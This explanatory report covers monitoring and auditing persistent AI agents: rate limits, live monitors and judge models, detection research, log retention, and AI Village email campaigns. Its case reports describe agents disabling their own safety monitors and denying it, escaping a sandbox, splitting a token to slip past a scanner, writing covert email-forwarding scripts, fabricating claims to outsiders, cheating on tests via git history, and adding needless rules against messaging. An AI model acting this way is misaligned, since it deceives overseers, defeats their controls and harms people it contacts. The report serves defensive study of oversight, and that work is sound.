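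The service with the outage received the fewest requests of the three. This makes sense if a database query takes much more computing than fetching a page, which is why counting requests can mislead. A website can adapt the token bucket by requiring one permit for a page and perhaps 50 for a complicated query. The foundation had also complained about the cost of bots before these agents appeared. In 2025 it reported that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024 and accounted for 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic.

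### Model providers' limits on always-on use

Model providers have a financial reason to limit persistent agents. In April 2026 Anthropic tightened its rules on using Claude with third-party agents, which run on other developers' scaffolds. PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* gives the example of a developer whose agent manages email and a shared inbox all night. By morning the agent has used more computing than most users do in a month, and a flat fee of $20 a month makes little sense for that much use.

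A flat monthly fee works for people because they don't use the model around the clock, but an agent's half-hourly checks alone can cost more than the fee. Suppose each check sends the model 10,000 tokens of instructions and memory, at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens. Forty-eight checks a day then use 480,000 tokens, which costs about $43 a month before the agent has done any useful work.

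Rate limits and spending caps control costs, and they would make sense even if every agent behaved perfectly. They may also improve safety by making operators less willing to leave agents running for no purpose. But a provider that charges by the token earns more from a busy agent, so it has less reason to limit the agent once the operator pays for all of its usage. A cap at one provider also doesn't limit an agent's total usage if the agent can switch to models from other companies.

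A large bill is a crude warning of misuse, and an operator with free usage doesn't get one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did not notice the illicit use of API credits worth about $600,000 (METR, 2026). A model developer had given it the credits for free, so there was "no natural token spend ceiling". Some of the warning signs also looked like normal activity, because METR's staff were used to running large experiments and seeing strange rate-limit errors, many of which did not reflect high usage. Not every user could see the data on rate-limited requests in METR's dashboard. An operator with free credits should set an artificial budget and have the alert sent to somebody other than the agent.

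A dollar budget is also a poor way to detect cheap loops. At the price assumed above, the 60,000-token loop between Ash and Flux would have cost 18 cents. A monthly cap of $50 would not have stopped it, but a cap of 20 consecutive replies between two agents would have stopped it quickly.

### How low to set the limit

A limit is most useful when it keeps agents' output within what people can check or clean up. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes a human moderator who deleted about 100 pages a day for several days in June 2026 while agents created about 400 a day. Each day of agent activity created four days of work for the moderator, and the clean-up continued for five weeks after the edits stopped. A site-wide limit of 100 new pages a day would have let the moderator keep up. A limit on each agent would have barely reduced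 the total, because the thousands of agents averaged only a few edits each.

A site-wide limit also restricts human users. Once the agents have used up the day's 100 pages, a human contributor can't add one either. GNOME, a free software project, restricted how often visitors who weren't logged in could view proposed code changes. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, this also caused problems for human guests. GNOME eventually switched to Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser perform a small computation before the page loads. Anubis doesn't have to identify the visitor, but the computation also burdens people with old computers.

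An operator can choose her own limit in much the same way. The 19 overnight emails in the earlier example are about as many as she could read over breakfast, and if the first few are wrong, she can stop the agent and apologise to the recipients. If there were 2,880 emails, she probably could not finish reading them that week.

Even a very tight limit allows the first action. Ash's first leak of email records took one reply, and the MJ Rathbun attack took one blog post. An operator who cannot accept one such post has to start the bucket for public posts at zero and add each permit by hand, which means approving every post.

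## Monitoring an agent while it runs

An operator who doesn't want to approve every post can let the agent act and have a monitor interrupt it when something looks wrong. Most of what a persistent agent does is harmless, so examining every action closely would waste time and money. The usual design is to run a cheap test on every action and examine only a few closely.

### From event to alarm

Suppose the researcher's agent uses a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that somebody has published for agents to reuse. The skill is for checking citations. One instruction tells the agent to run a script that refreshes a cache, and the script also uploads the machine's private login keys to a stranger's server. A live monitor could handle this in five steps:

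1. The scaffold holds the command before it runs and copies it to a log.
2. A cheap test compares the command with fixed rules or with the agent's usual behaviour. A rule might select any script that the agent has never run before.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads the selected command along with the agent's task and recent actions, and rates how harmful it looks.
4. If the rating is bad enough, the monitor raises an alarm and attaches the records behind it.
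5. The monitor blocks the command, pauses the session until a person has looked at it, or shuts the agent down.

The monitor can prevent a command from doing harm only if the judge finishes before the command runs. A monitor that reads the log afterwards can cut short a loop or a flood of emails, but it can't recover a stolen key. If the monitor blocks one command, the agent can still try another route. Pausing the agent keeps the session intact, so the operator can resume it after a false alarm, but an agent paused at 3 a.m. will probably stay idle until morning.

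The agent must also be unable to switch the monitor off. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases from October 2026. OpenAI's staff had told one agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and the agent took this as permission to turn off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then denied it to the programmer. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were overzealous or have a tendency to evade monitoring. In either case, the operator should run the monitor on a separate machine, under credentials that the agent doesn't have.

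### What each kind of record shows

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| System calls (programs' requests to the kernel) | Every file, program and server that the agent or its scripts use | The purpose of an action and the meaning of a message |
| Tool calls | The command or message that the agent submitted | What a script does after it starts |
| Sequences of actions | Patterns across several steps, such as reading a secret and later sending a file | Harm from a single ordinary-looking step |
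| Chain of thought | The agent's stated reason for an action | Reasons the model doesn't write down |

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses the citation skill to show how much a log of tool calls leaves out. The agent's own log contains one call, which finished without an error, but the system calls show a program opening the private key and then connecting to the stranger's server.

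AgentSpy runs the agent in a virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. Its security rules forbid four kinds of behaviour: reading credentials, changing files outside the working folder, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting servers that aren't on an approved list. It uses no language model, so the same record always produces the same alarms, and text on a web page can't influence the result.

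The researchers tested these rules on five attacks, each in a skill's script: stealing data, destroying data, disrupting the machine, installing malware and planting a backdoor. They ran OpenAI's Codex five times with each malicious instruction and five times without it, 50 runs in all. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those. It missed every backdoor because the backdoor script changed only a file in the working folder, and no rule applied to that. The change added a stranger's server to the list of places where the project could send its code.

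AgentSpy raised no alarm in the 32 runs without an attack, but a monitor that raises false alarms in 9% of such runs would still have about a one in 20 chance of raising none in 32. The researchers also found no significant slowdown from the monitoring, but they timed only ten runs per condition, enough to detect only a large slowdown.

In a separate part of the study, two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. They found behavior that an operator who checked only the finished work would have missed. In 16 of the combinations, the agent had done something unrelated to the task, such as contacting a service it didn't need. In six, it had read the test files used for grading.

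Bühler and colleagues use AgentSpy's security rules to vet a skill before anyone relies on it, so an attack runs to the end inside a disposable machine. The same rules could work while an agent is running, because a single system call is enough to raise an alarm. But they would do little about misuse of communication tools, such as Ash's leak of email records through its ordinary mail and chat access.

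### Choosing which actions to examine

A judge model can read the message itself, but each reading costs money. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measures how much detection an operator loses by sending only some actions to the judge. Cheap rules select those actions based on either a single action, such as a shell command containing certain words, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. The judge rates each selected action benign, suspicious or malicious before it runs. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones stop the agent.

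The researchers started with a single rule that sent the judge every action that could change something or send information out. A language model then revised the rules and the judge's instructions over five rounds. The system kept a revision only if it raised a score. The score was the share of harmful runs detected, minus the share of harmless runs flagged, minus a small penalty for the tokens used.

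The main test replayed recorded runs of four older models on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. The 149 test runs, 81 of them harmful, came from tasks not used in the tuning.

| Set-up | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Judge calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge examines every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
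| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules saved about 69% of the tokens and halved the false alarms, but missed roughly nine more harmful runs in every hundred. Some of the misses came from poor records. The benchmark logs a browser click by the element's number, so the rules couldn't distinguish a click on "Delete" from one on "Next".

The 72.8% detection rate is partly accidental, because Zhang and colleagues counted safety-filter refusals as detections. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's filter refused some requests because the logs contained harmful material. Of the 59 detections, 14 came from refusals alone. In one case, the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots triggered the filter. Without the refusals, the detection rate could have been as low as 55.6%. The false-alarm rate was also unstable, and was 24.2% on a separate validation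 set. The researchers also left out runs on which the benchmark's two labels disagreed, which are probably the harder ones.

The researchers also simulated two attacks on groups of agents, with ten attack runs and ten harmless runs for each. The monitor stopped all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms. The researchers want to add harmless runs that include legitimate sensitive operations. Until they do, the absence of false alarms is only mildly encouraging.

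For a persistent agent, the three-strikes rule would need to change so that suspicious ratings expire. The benchmark runs had only about eight judged actions each. If the judge checks an agent 48 times a day and wrongly rates it suspicious 1% of the time, the agent will collect three strikes in about six days without doing anything wrong.

An operator can also check for changes in an agent's behaviour with little computation. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a system called RiskGate, which compares an agent's recent actions with those in a reference period. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)), where q(i) is the usual share of action i and p(i) is its recent share. Suppose 70% of an agent's tool calls normally read something, 25% write notes and 5% send email. If reading falls to 40%, notes fall to 20% and email rises to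 40%, D is about 0.56, compared with zero if nothing had changed. A high D doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, because the operator may have asked the agent to send out invitations.

RiskGate also checks for suspicious sequences of actions. One transfer of $4,800 is ordinary, but five in a row to the same account look like an attempt to stay under a reporting threshold. Each stage can tighten the previous stage's decision but never relax it, and a kill switch is the last resort. The design is plausible, but Marín and Chaudhary leave measuring its performance to later work. So far they have written the software and argued on paper that it covers known failures.

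One result comes from an agent in real use. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) reports on 347 tasks recorded over eight days on DunCrew, a system that runs agents on the user's own device. The software labels each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and a monitor called Governor checks the labels for risky patterns. When it finds one, it adds a corrective instruction to the model's next prompt. The only three-step pattern significantly linked to failure was plan-explore-plan. Of the 42 tasks containing it, 83% succeeded, against 92.5% of all tasks.

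With Governor, the success rate was 6.2 percentage points higher than before and token use was 44% lower. This before-and-after comparison covered 101 and 246 tasks, so an easier mix of tasks could account for some of the gain. Deng measured whether the agent finished its tasks but did not measure whether it harmed anyone.

### Misbehaviour that no rule describes

Rules and judges work best on problems that somebody has already thought of. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 judge an agent that was cheating on a coding test. The agent had run git log, a command that lists a project's past changes, and found the official answer there. Claude called this a routine step and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the trick.

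Their tool, Hodoscope, leaves the judgement to a person and tries to show that person the right actions first. It splits the logs into single actions and has a language model summarise each one without the details of the project. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar actions get similar numbers, and the software arranges them all on a flat map. For each group of runs g, it then computes a difference at every point p of the map:

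Δ(p) = (density of group g at p) − (average density of the other groups at p)

A high value means that one group does something the others mostly don't. A group might be all the runs of one model, or one model's runs on a particular test. The reviewer reads a few actions from the regions with high values and decides whether they matter.

Hodoscope was tested on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of benchmark logs. It revealed a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, another coding benchmark, that let agents copy the answers from the project's history. After the maintainers fixed it, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In Hodoscope's suggested reading order, the first confirmed case of cheating came at the 1st, 3rd or 4th action on average, depending on the benchmark, compared with the 6th, 29th or 91st in random order.

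Hodoscope needs a group that behaves differently, because cheating doesn't stand out if every agent in the comparison cheats in the same way. It works on finished logs, so it can't pause an agent, and like AgentSpy and the two-stage monitor, it has no results from deployed agents. But it can indirectly improve a live monitor. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the cheating to the judges' instructions, weaker judges improved by up to 6.5 points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

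### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions and 100 of them are bad. Its monitor detects 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. The monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real problems, is 90/1,089, or about 8%.

In general, if p is the share of sessions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

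precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When bad sessions are rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. In this example, perfect detection would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

The problem tends not to show up in benchmarks because a large share of their runs are harmful. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the tuned monitor raised 59 true alarms and 4 false ones, a precision of 94%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the company above would get about 73 true alarms and 5,900 false ones, a precision of 1.2%.

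A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 81 true and 50 false alarms remain, and precision rises to about 62%. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 22 hours to read them all, down from about 180. However, the company would detect 81 of the 100 bad sessions, down from 90.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, which may well be false. A rule and a judge can wrongly flag a session for the same reason, for example when an administrator asks an agent to delete hundreds of old accounts at midnight. Suppose 200 of the 999 false alarms come from sessions like this, and the second check keeps 80% of them but still removes 95% of the rest. About 200 false alarms then remain instead of 50, and precision is only 29%. In the two-stage design, the judge also receives a description of the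 rule that fired, which could bias it towards agreeing.

Two checks can also miss the same problems. If both read the agent's log, neither will detect what a script does after it starts. Their errors are more likely to be independent if the second check reads a different kind of record, such as system calls instead of tool calls, or at least uses a different model.

### How OpenAI monitored a long-running model

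OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In one task, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on a public GitHub project to follow that project's own instructions.

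In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so no complete token passed through the scanner. A monitor that checks one action at a time is poorly suited to catching this.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the session and can let the model continue. After these changes, OpenAI restored limited access.

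The evidence that the new monitor works is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the misses were all low in severity, but it published no counts or false-alarm rate. "Low severity" understates at least one of the misses, in which the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

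On 20 July 2026, OpenAI also reported that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI had detected suspicious internal activity only the day before, about a week after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A few weeks without a detected incident are therefore weak evidence that a monitor catches everything.

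The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less. The base-rate calculation suggests why a developer would have to do this. The person who decides whether to resume a session also wants the work finished, so this review may have the same weakness as approval prompts.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that would be harder to catch. According to the Hindustan Times, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context was reset. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injection, but isn't certain.

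Until such a script runs, the agent has only created a file. AgentSpy's rules permit that inside the working folder, and a test for drift would count it as one more write. A judge that read the script could recognise its purpose, but only if the simple rules sent it the file. The danger would also last longer with a persistent agent, which could find and run the script in a later session. A monitor that restarted with each session would have no record of where the script came from.

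### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor can understand an agent's actions more easily by reading its chain of thought. When OpenAI's model split the login token, it wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get around the scanner. That plan would have been harder to work out from the commands alone.

Bühler and colleagues point out that some model providers return an agent's reasoning in encrypted form, which leaves the operator with only a log of actions. The provider can still read the reasoning, but it doesn't see what the agent's scripts do on the operator's machine, and the scripts themselves have no chain of thought.

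The text may also be misleading. A model generates its chain of thought the same way it generates any other text, so the reason it states may not be what produced the action. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues allow for a compromised agent that deliberately records false reasoning. Training could make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the bad plan or by leaving it out of the text, and the monitor can't distinguish the two.

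The log that the judge reads includes web pages and emails from strangers, and text in them can mislead the judge much as prompt injection misleads the agent. An operator should therefore pause the agent when its reasoning is alarming, but should still run the usual checks on its actions when the reasoning looks innocent.

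## Reviewing logs for problems nobody reported

A live monitor has to judge an action before anyone knows how it will turn out. Someone who reads the activity log a month later can also see which emails bounced and who complained, and can compare what the agent claimed with what it did. Reviewers can therefore find problems that never triggered an alert, but only if the operator has kept the right records and can pick out a few bad entries among a hundred thousand ordinary ones.

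### What a usable log contains

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed activity logs mainly as a way to trace harm back to its source. Both the company that deploys an agent and the services the agent uses would record some of its inputs and outputs. The logs could range from short summaries to records of everything the agent does, with more detail for riskier work. A log used to answer questions months later needs roughly the following records.

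| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of every component, including model calls and messages between agents | What did the agent know when it acted, and who told it? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the agent do what it reported? |
| Every version of the memory files | When did a false claim enter the agent's memory? |
| Model version, and changes to prompts and tools | Did the agent behave differently because somebody had changed it? |
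| Permissions at the time | Did the agent's instructions allow the action? |
| Timestamps, and an identifier for each agent and session | What happened first, and which agent did it? |

Many logs lack information that a reviewer needs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly record inputs, outputs and running costs, but fewer record an agent's reasoning or permissions. The systems also cover single agents better than the links between agents. Permissions are easy to overlook, but a log should record them because they change. If a researcher's agent emailed a stranger in March, she needs to know whether its instructions allowed that in March, but the AGENTS.md file on her disk contains only the current instructions.

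Wang and colleagues describe Watson, a system that uses a language model to infer an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs when the log doesn't include it. The inferred reasoning may help a reviewer follow a long log, but it is another model's guess and shouldn't count as evidence of what the agent intended.

AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* gives researchers a real log of this kind. AI Digest, a non-profit project, has run the AI Village since April 2025. In it, agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer, an email account and access to a group chat. The dataset contains about 1.14 million steps of computer use, with screenshots, as well as 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. It leaves out the exact prompts but includes a dated list of changes to the scaffold. Without that list, a researcher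 who saw the agents stop emailing strangers at the end of 2025 might conclude that newer models were more considerate, when the staff had actually changed the prompt.

AI Digest warns researchers to check an agent's account of its own work against the screenshots. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game in which one agent accidentally announced in the chat that it was the secret saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped record, but the denial was so confident that others began to doubt the record, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised.

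Even an accurate log can mislead. Another time, the Village's agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When humans told them so, they pointed to their logs, which showed only that they had searched for it.

### How long to keep it

Thirty days of logs may be enough for a chatbot, but a persistent agent can act in September on a note it wrote in April. Chan and colleagues add that harm may appear only after an agent has stopped running, and that its user may start another agent with the same memory. They conclude that logs may have to be kept for a significant time after the agent stops, and that an investigator may have to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work.

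An agent's current memory is a poor substitute for old logs because the agent keeps rewriting it. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith explains that after every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages each agent to write down what it wants to remember. Once the memory exceeds a certain length, the agent has to shorten it. Kozobarich observes that conclusions survive this process better than the doubts attached to them, so a memory may still include "I verified this" long after it has lost any record of how the agent did so.

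Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that when OpenAI's o3 couldn't find a piece of data, it often wrote a plausible placeholder into its memory and later treated it as real data. Only older versions of the memory show where the placeholder came from, so a sensible minimum is to keep the records behind a memory entry for as long as any agent can read that entry.

Privacy is a much better reason to delete old logs than storage space, which is rarely a problem. At an assumed 200 KB each, 1.14 million screenshots would take up about 230 GB, which fits on a cheap external drive.

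### Whose information is in the log

The log of an agent that manages email contains other people's messages. Chan and colleagues point out that such logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. If agents come to do most of a person's errands, their logs will be close to a record of that person's life, which a government or company could use for surveillance.

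Model providers offer business customers services that keep few or no logs, though Google's version in 2024 still kept them for 72 hours. A provider can run a live filter without storing anything, which protects confidential material, but the provider will then have no records to review if a problem surfaces a week later.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting who can see logs as well as what is recorded. A researcher might see only totals, or records without names, while an investigator could request identifiable records after showing a compelling need. An operator could also delete some records sooner than others, for instance incoming mail before outgoing mail, because the strangers who wrote it never agreed to have it stored. But deleting incoming mail early could remove useful evidence. In the AI Village's worst email campaign, the best evidence that the agents were making false claims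 was a charity's reply in their inboxes.

The Village publishes nearly everything. AI Digest removes passwords and some screenshots that contain personal information, and researchers must promise not to re-identify anyone to get the full dataset. The agents' emails carry a notice that conversations are public by default, but recipients see it only after an agent has found their address and emailed them. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) quoted from the transcripts that load with the Village's website and removed the recipients' addresses himself.

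### About 300 emails

In autumn 2025, four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Tekofsky reports that most contained false statements.

The first batch came from agents working to reduce global poverty. They had built a web tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and they wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, with two rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Claude Haiku 4.5 then told other charities that Heifer had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, but after dozens of emails it was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide. Its memory contained both the rejection and the claim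 of social proof.

The second batch suggests that the agents didn't need a rumour to start making false claims, although this looks like one spreading through a group. They had no misread letter to start from when they promoted a daily puzzle game, but they still invented player numbers and testimonials from teachers. Most agents began accurately and drifted from the facts after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only truthful emails, and Tekofsky half-seriously calls it the most honest agent in the Village. But it wrote only seven, so it may have stopped before it would have started to drift.

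Only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses as well. Nobody had designed this protection, and agents that were better at finding addresses would have reached more people.

### 64 cases in 109,000 summaries

When Tekofsky wrote about these emails in November 2025, the staff had not noticed any case in which an agent said it intended to lie and then did. False claims like those in the emails led them to look systematically. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, published the following February, reports that they reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did it, for example by reporting a made-up web address or an action it had never taken.

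Some of the 64 may date from after November, but the staff had probably overlooked many of them while watching the agents for months. Simple arithmetic explains how. If a share p of the entries are bad and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is 64/109,000, or about 0.06%. A reviewer who reads 1,000 entries has a 56% chance of finding nothing. To cut that chance to 5%, the reviewer needs n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is about 5,100 entries. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 42 hours.

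A sample of 5,100 would contain three cases on average. That is enough to show that the problem exists, but too few to estimate well how common it is. A reviewer who found exactly three could say with 95% confidence only that the full set contained between 13 and 187 cases.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer picks individual entries at random from the whole log. Reading a whole day at a time is more natural, because a strange remark makes more sense in context, but the reviewer is then more likely to miss cases that cluster on a few days. Suppose the 64 cases all fell on 10 of 270 days. A reviewer who read 10 random days in full, or about 4,000 entries, would have a 68% chance of missing all 64, compared with 9% for a reviewer who read 4,000 entries picked at random.

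Choosing carefully which logs to sample can help far more than reading more logs. Over half of the 300 emails contained false claims, so ten picked at random had less than a one in a thousand chance of all being accurate. An operator with half an hour a week should probably use it to read messages the agent sent to outsiders, where errors do the most harm, and leave the chain of thought for a separate search.

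### Searching with a model

A person would need about 900 hours to read all 109,000 summaries at 30 seconds each. A language model could do it much faster. If each summary and the instructions for judging it came to 500 tokens, the search would use about 55 million tokens and cost about $160 at the price of $3 per million assumed earlier. Tekofsky doesn't explain how the staff searched, so there is no estimate of how many cases they missed beyond the 64 they found.

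False alarms are less of a problem here than for a live monitor, because no agent is waiting for an answer. At the 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate assumed earlier for a live monitor, the reviewer would get 58 real cases mixed in with about 1,090 false alarms. At 30 seconds each, the reviewer could read them all in under ten hours.

Wang and colleagues describe several ways to search long logs. George and colleagues look for loops by checking whether the same chain of program calls keeps recurring while the text it produces barely changes. Arike and colleagues have a model extract the relevant passages before making a judgement. The judge then doesn't have to read pages of routine clicks, but it can't consider anything the extraction step left out. Of the nine anomaly-detection methods that the survey compares, six produce a result only for the run as a whole, so the reviewer still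 has to find the step that went wrong.

A model that reads one log entry at a time may also miss a fabrication that spans two entries. An agent might decide in one session to invent a web address and report it in the next, with only a line of memory connecting the two. The operator can estimate how much the search misses by planting known cases in the log and counting how many it finds. Reading a random sample of the unflagged entries works less well, because missed cases are rare and the sample will probably contain few of them.

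The worst gap arises because the Village's staff searched for stated intent. Tekofsky found no stated intent to lie or exaggerate in the reasoning behind the Claude models' false emails. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up engagement figures for the puzzle game, the only justification in its chain of thought was that growth metrics would demonstrate relevance. Even a flawless search for stated intent would have missed the whole campaign, which contained more false emails than the 64 cases the staff's search found.

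To catch those, a reviewer has to compare claims with records. Some of the systems in Wang and colleagues' survey help by recording which earlier data each output came from (its lineage). A search for statements about Heifer with no supporting message from Heifer would have flagged the false emails, whatever the agents were thinking. It would also raise many false alarms, because many true statements a model makes come from its training and have no source in the log.

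In the Village's chess tournament, agents were supposed to choose their own moves. By comparing the results with the agents' actions, the staff discovered that every win by checkmate came from an agent using Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. Someone who saw only the results table would probably have concluded that some models had become good at chess.

### The thank-you emails

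The next problem involved emails that were mostly polite and accurate. On 22 December 2025, the staff asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day. By Christmas Day, a running tally stood at 157 acts, although hardly anyone had replied.

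One recipient, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, posted a furious response online. To work out what had happened, Willison downloaded the Village's public transcripts from its website and had Claude Code search them for Pike's name and build a timeline. Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then needed several sessions to fill in the form. After sending the email, it confirmed that its Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, but it had no similar check for whether Pike wanted the email.

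Two other programmers complained directly. Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop."

AI Digest's account of that week, which a model wrote, shows why model-written summaries should be checked against the original logs. It puts both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day. The agent's own record, as Willison reproduces it, shows the email to van Rossum going out at 10:28 a.m. Pacific time, or 18:28 UTC. If the account also uses UTC, it has van Rossum objecting 18 minutes before the agent emailed him.

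Willison argues that the staff had drawn the wrong lesson from the autumn emails. He thinks the mistakes in them mattered less than the decision to let agents email strangers without human review. The December emails support his view. The one sent to Pike contained no obvious falsehood, so a search for deception would have missed it, but counting messages to new addresses would have led staff to question the lack of review on the first day.

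On 26 December the staff told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and later that day extended the ban to contributions and comments on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, told Willison that they probably should have changed the prompt during the poverty goal. The problem was visible in the logs, and Tekofsky had published her analysis of those emails five weeks earlier, but the staff set a rule only after well-known programmers complained.

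### The Village in 2026

The ban was an instruction in a prompt, and Willison points out that there may have been no better option. An agent with a browser can always register for a free email account if somebody closes its current one. By June 2026 the staff had added an approval tool. Before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text, and a staff member approves the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to answer people who wrote to them first. This is much closer to the human review Willison wanted, though if staff refuse a request, the scaffold only tells the agent not to send the message.

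The logs have grown faster than anyone can read them. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day, or eight agent-hours. Kozobarich counts 27 agents running eight hours a day in 2026, or 216 agent-hours. Binksmith admits that the staff miss much of what happens, which is why they opened the full dataset to outside researchers in June. By November, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* was advertising grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people willing to search it.

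*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026) argues that the Village's logs already contained many of the behaviours that surprised people when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, such as agents appointing themselves leaders or dropping their assigned goals. The article acknowledges that its examples were chosen with hindsight. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest rate of deceiving other agents, but notes that this rate includes only the deceptions that staff have been able to detect.

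The same article describes a newer problem that is even harder to find in a log. Over the summer of 2026, agents running on GPT-5.6 began to limit their outreach more than their prompts required. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to contact other AI agents. Its log contains no bad messages, so a reviewer would have to notice that it didn't send the messages it was supposed to.

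## How websites identify agents

A request can look the same to a website whether a person, an agent or an ordinary script sent it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists several reasons a site might want to know more about the sender, such as working out who is liable for a bad purchase, keeping attackers out and giving agents a more efficient way to get information. Each purpose requires different facts. A site protecting its servers needs to know which requests share a source, while a bank about to move money needs to know whether the account holder approved the payment.

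Websites have four main methods, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the sender calls itself | Whether that is true |
| Published address range | The request came from a particular company's network | Which agent or customer on that network sent it |
| Signed request | The holder of a particular key sent it | Who asked for it, and whether they had the right to |
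| Proof of delegation | A particular user gave the agent certain permissions | Whether the user wanted this particular action |

### User-agent strings and address lists

A user-agent string is a line of text in a web request that names the software sending it. Anthropic's hosted browsing agent, for example, puts "Claude-Agent/1.0" in its string. The sender writes the string, so any program can copy another program's. In Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*, Jon Roberts, an executive at the publisher People Inc., says that when his company blocks crawlers that give their names, they come back anonymously, then disguised as humans, then as Google's crawler, and finally through ordinary people's home internet connections.

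If the company behind an agent publishes the IP addresses it uses, a site can check the agent's user-agent string against the sender's address. An address is harder to fake than a string because the site sends its reply to that address, and a sender who forges it never receives the page. Search Engine Journal compared its own server logs with these published lists in November 2026. It found lists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon for their main crawlers, but no official list for Meta's. A crawler identifying itself as Meta-WebIndexer visited the journal's site about 22,300 times a day, but without a list to check against, the journal could only label that figure an estimate.

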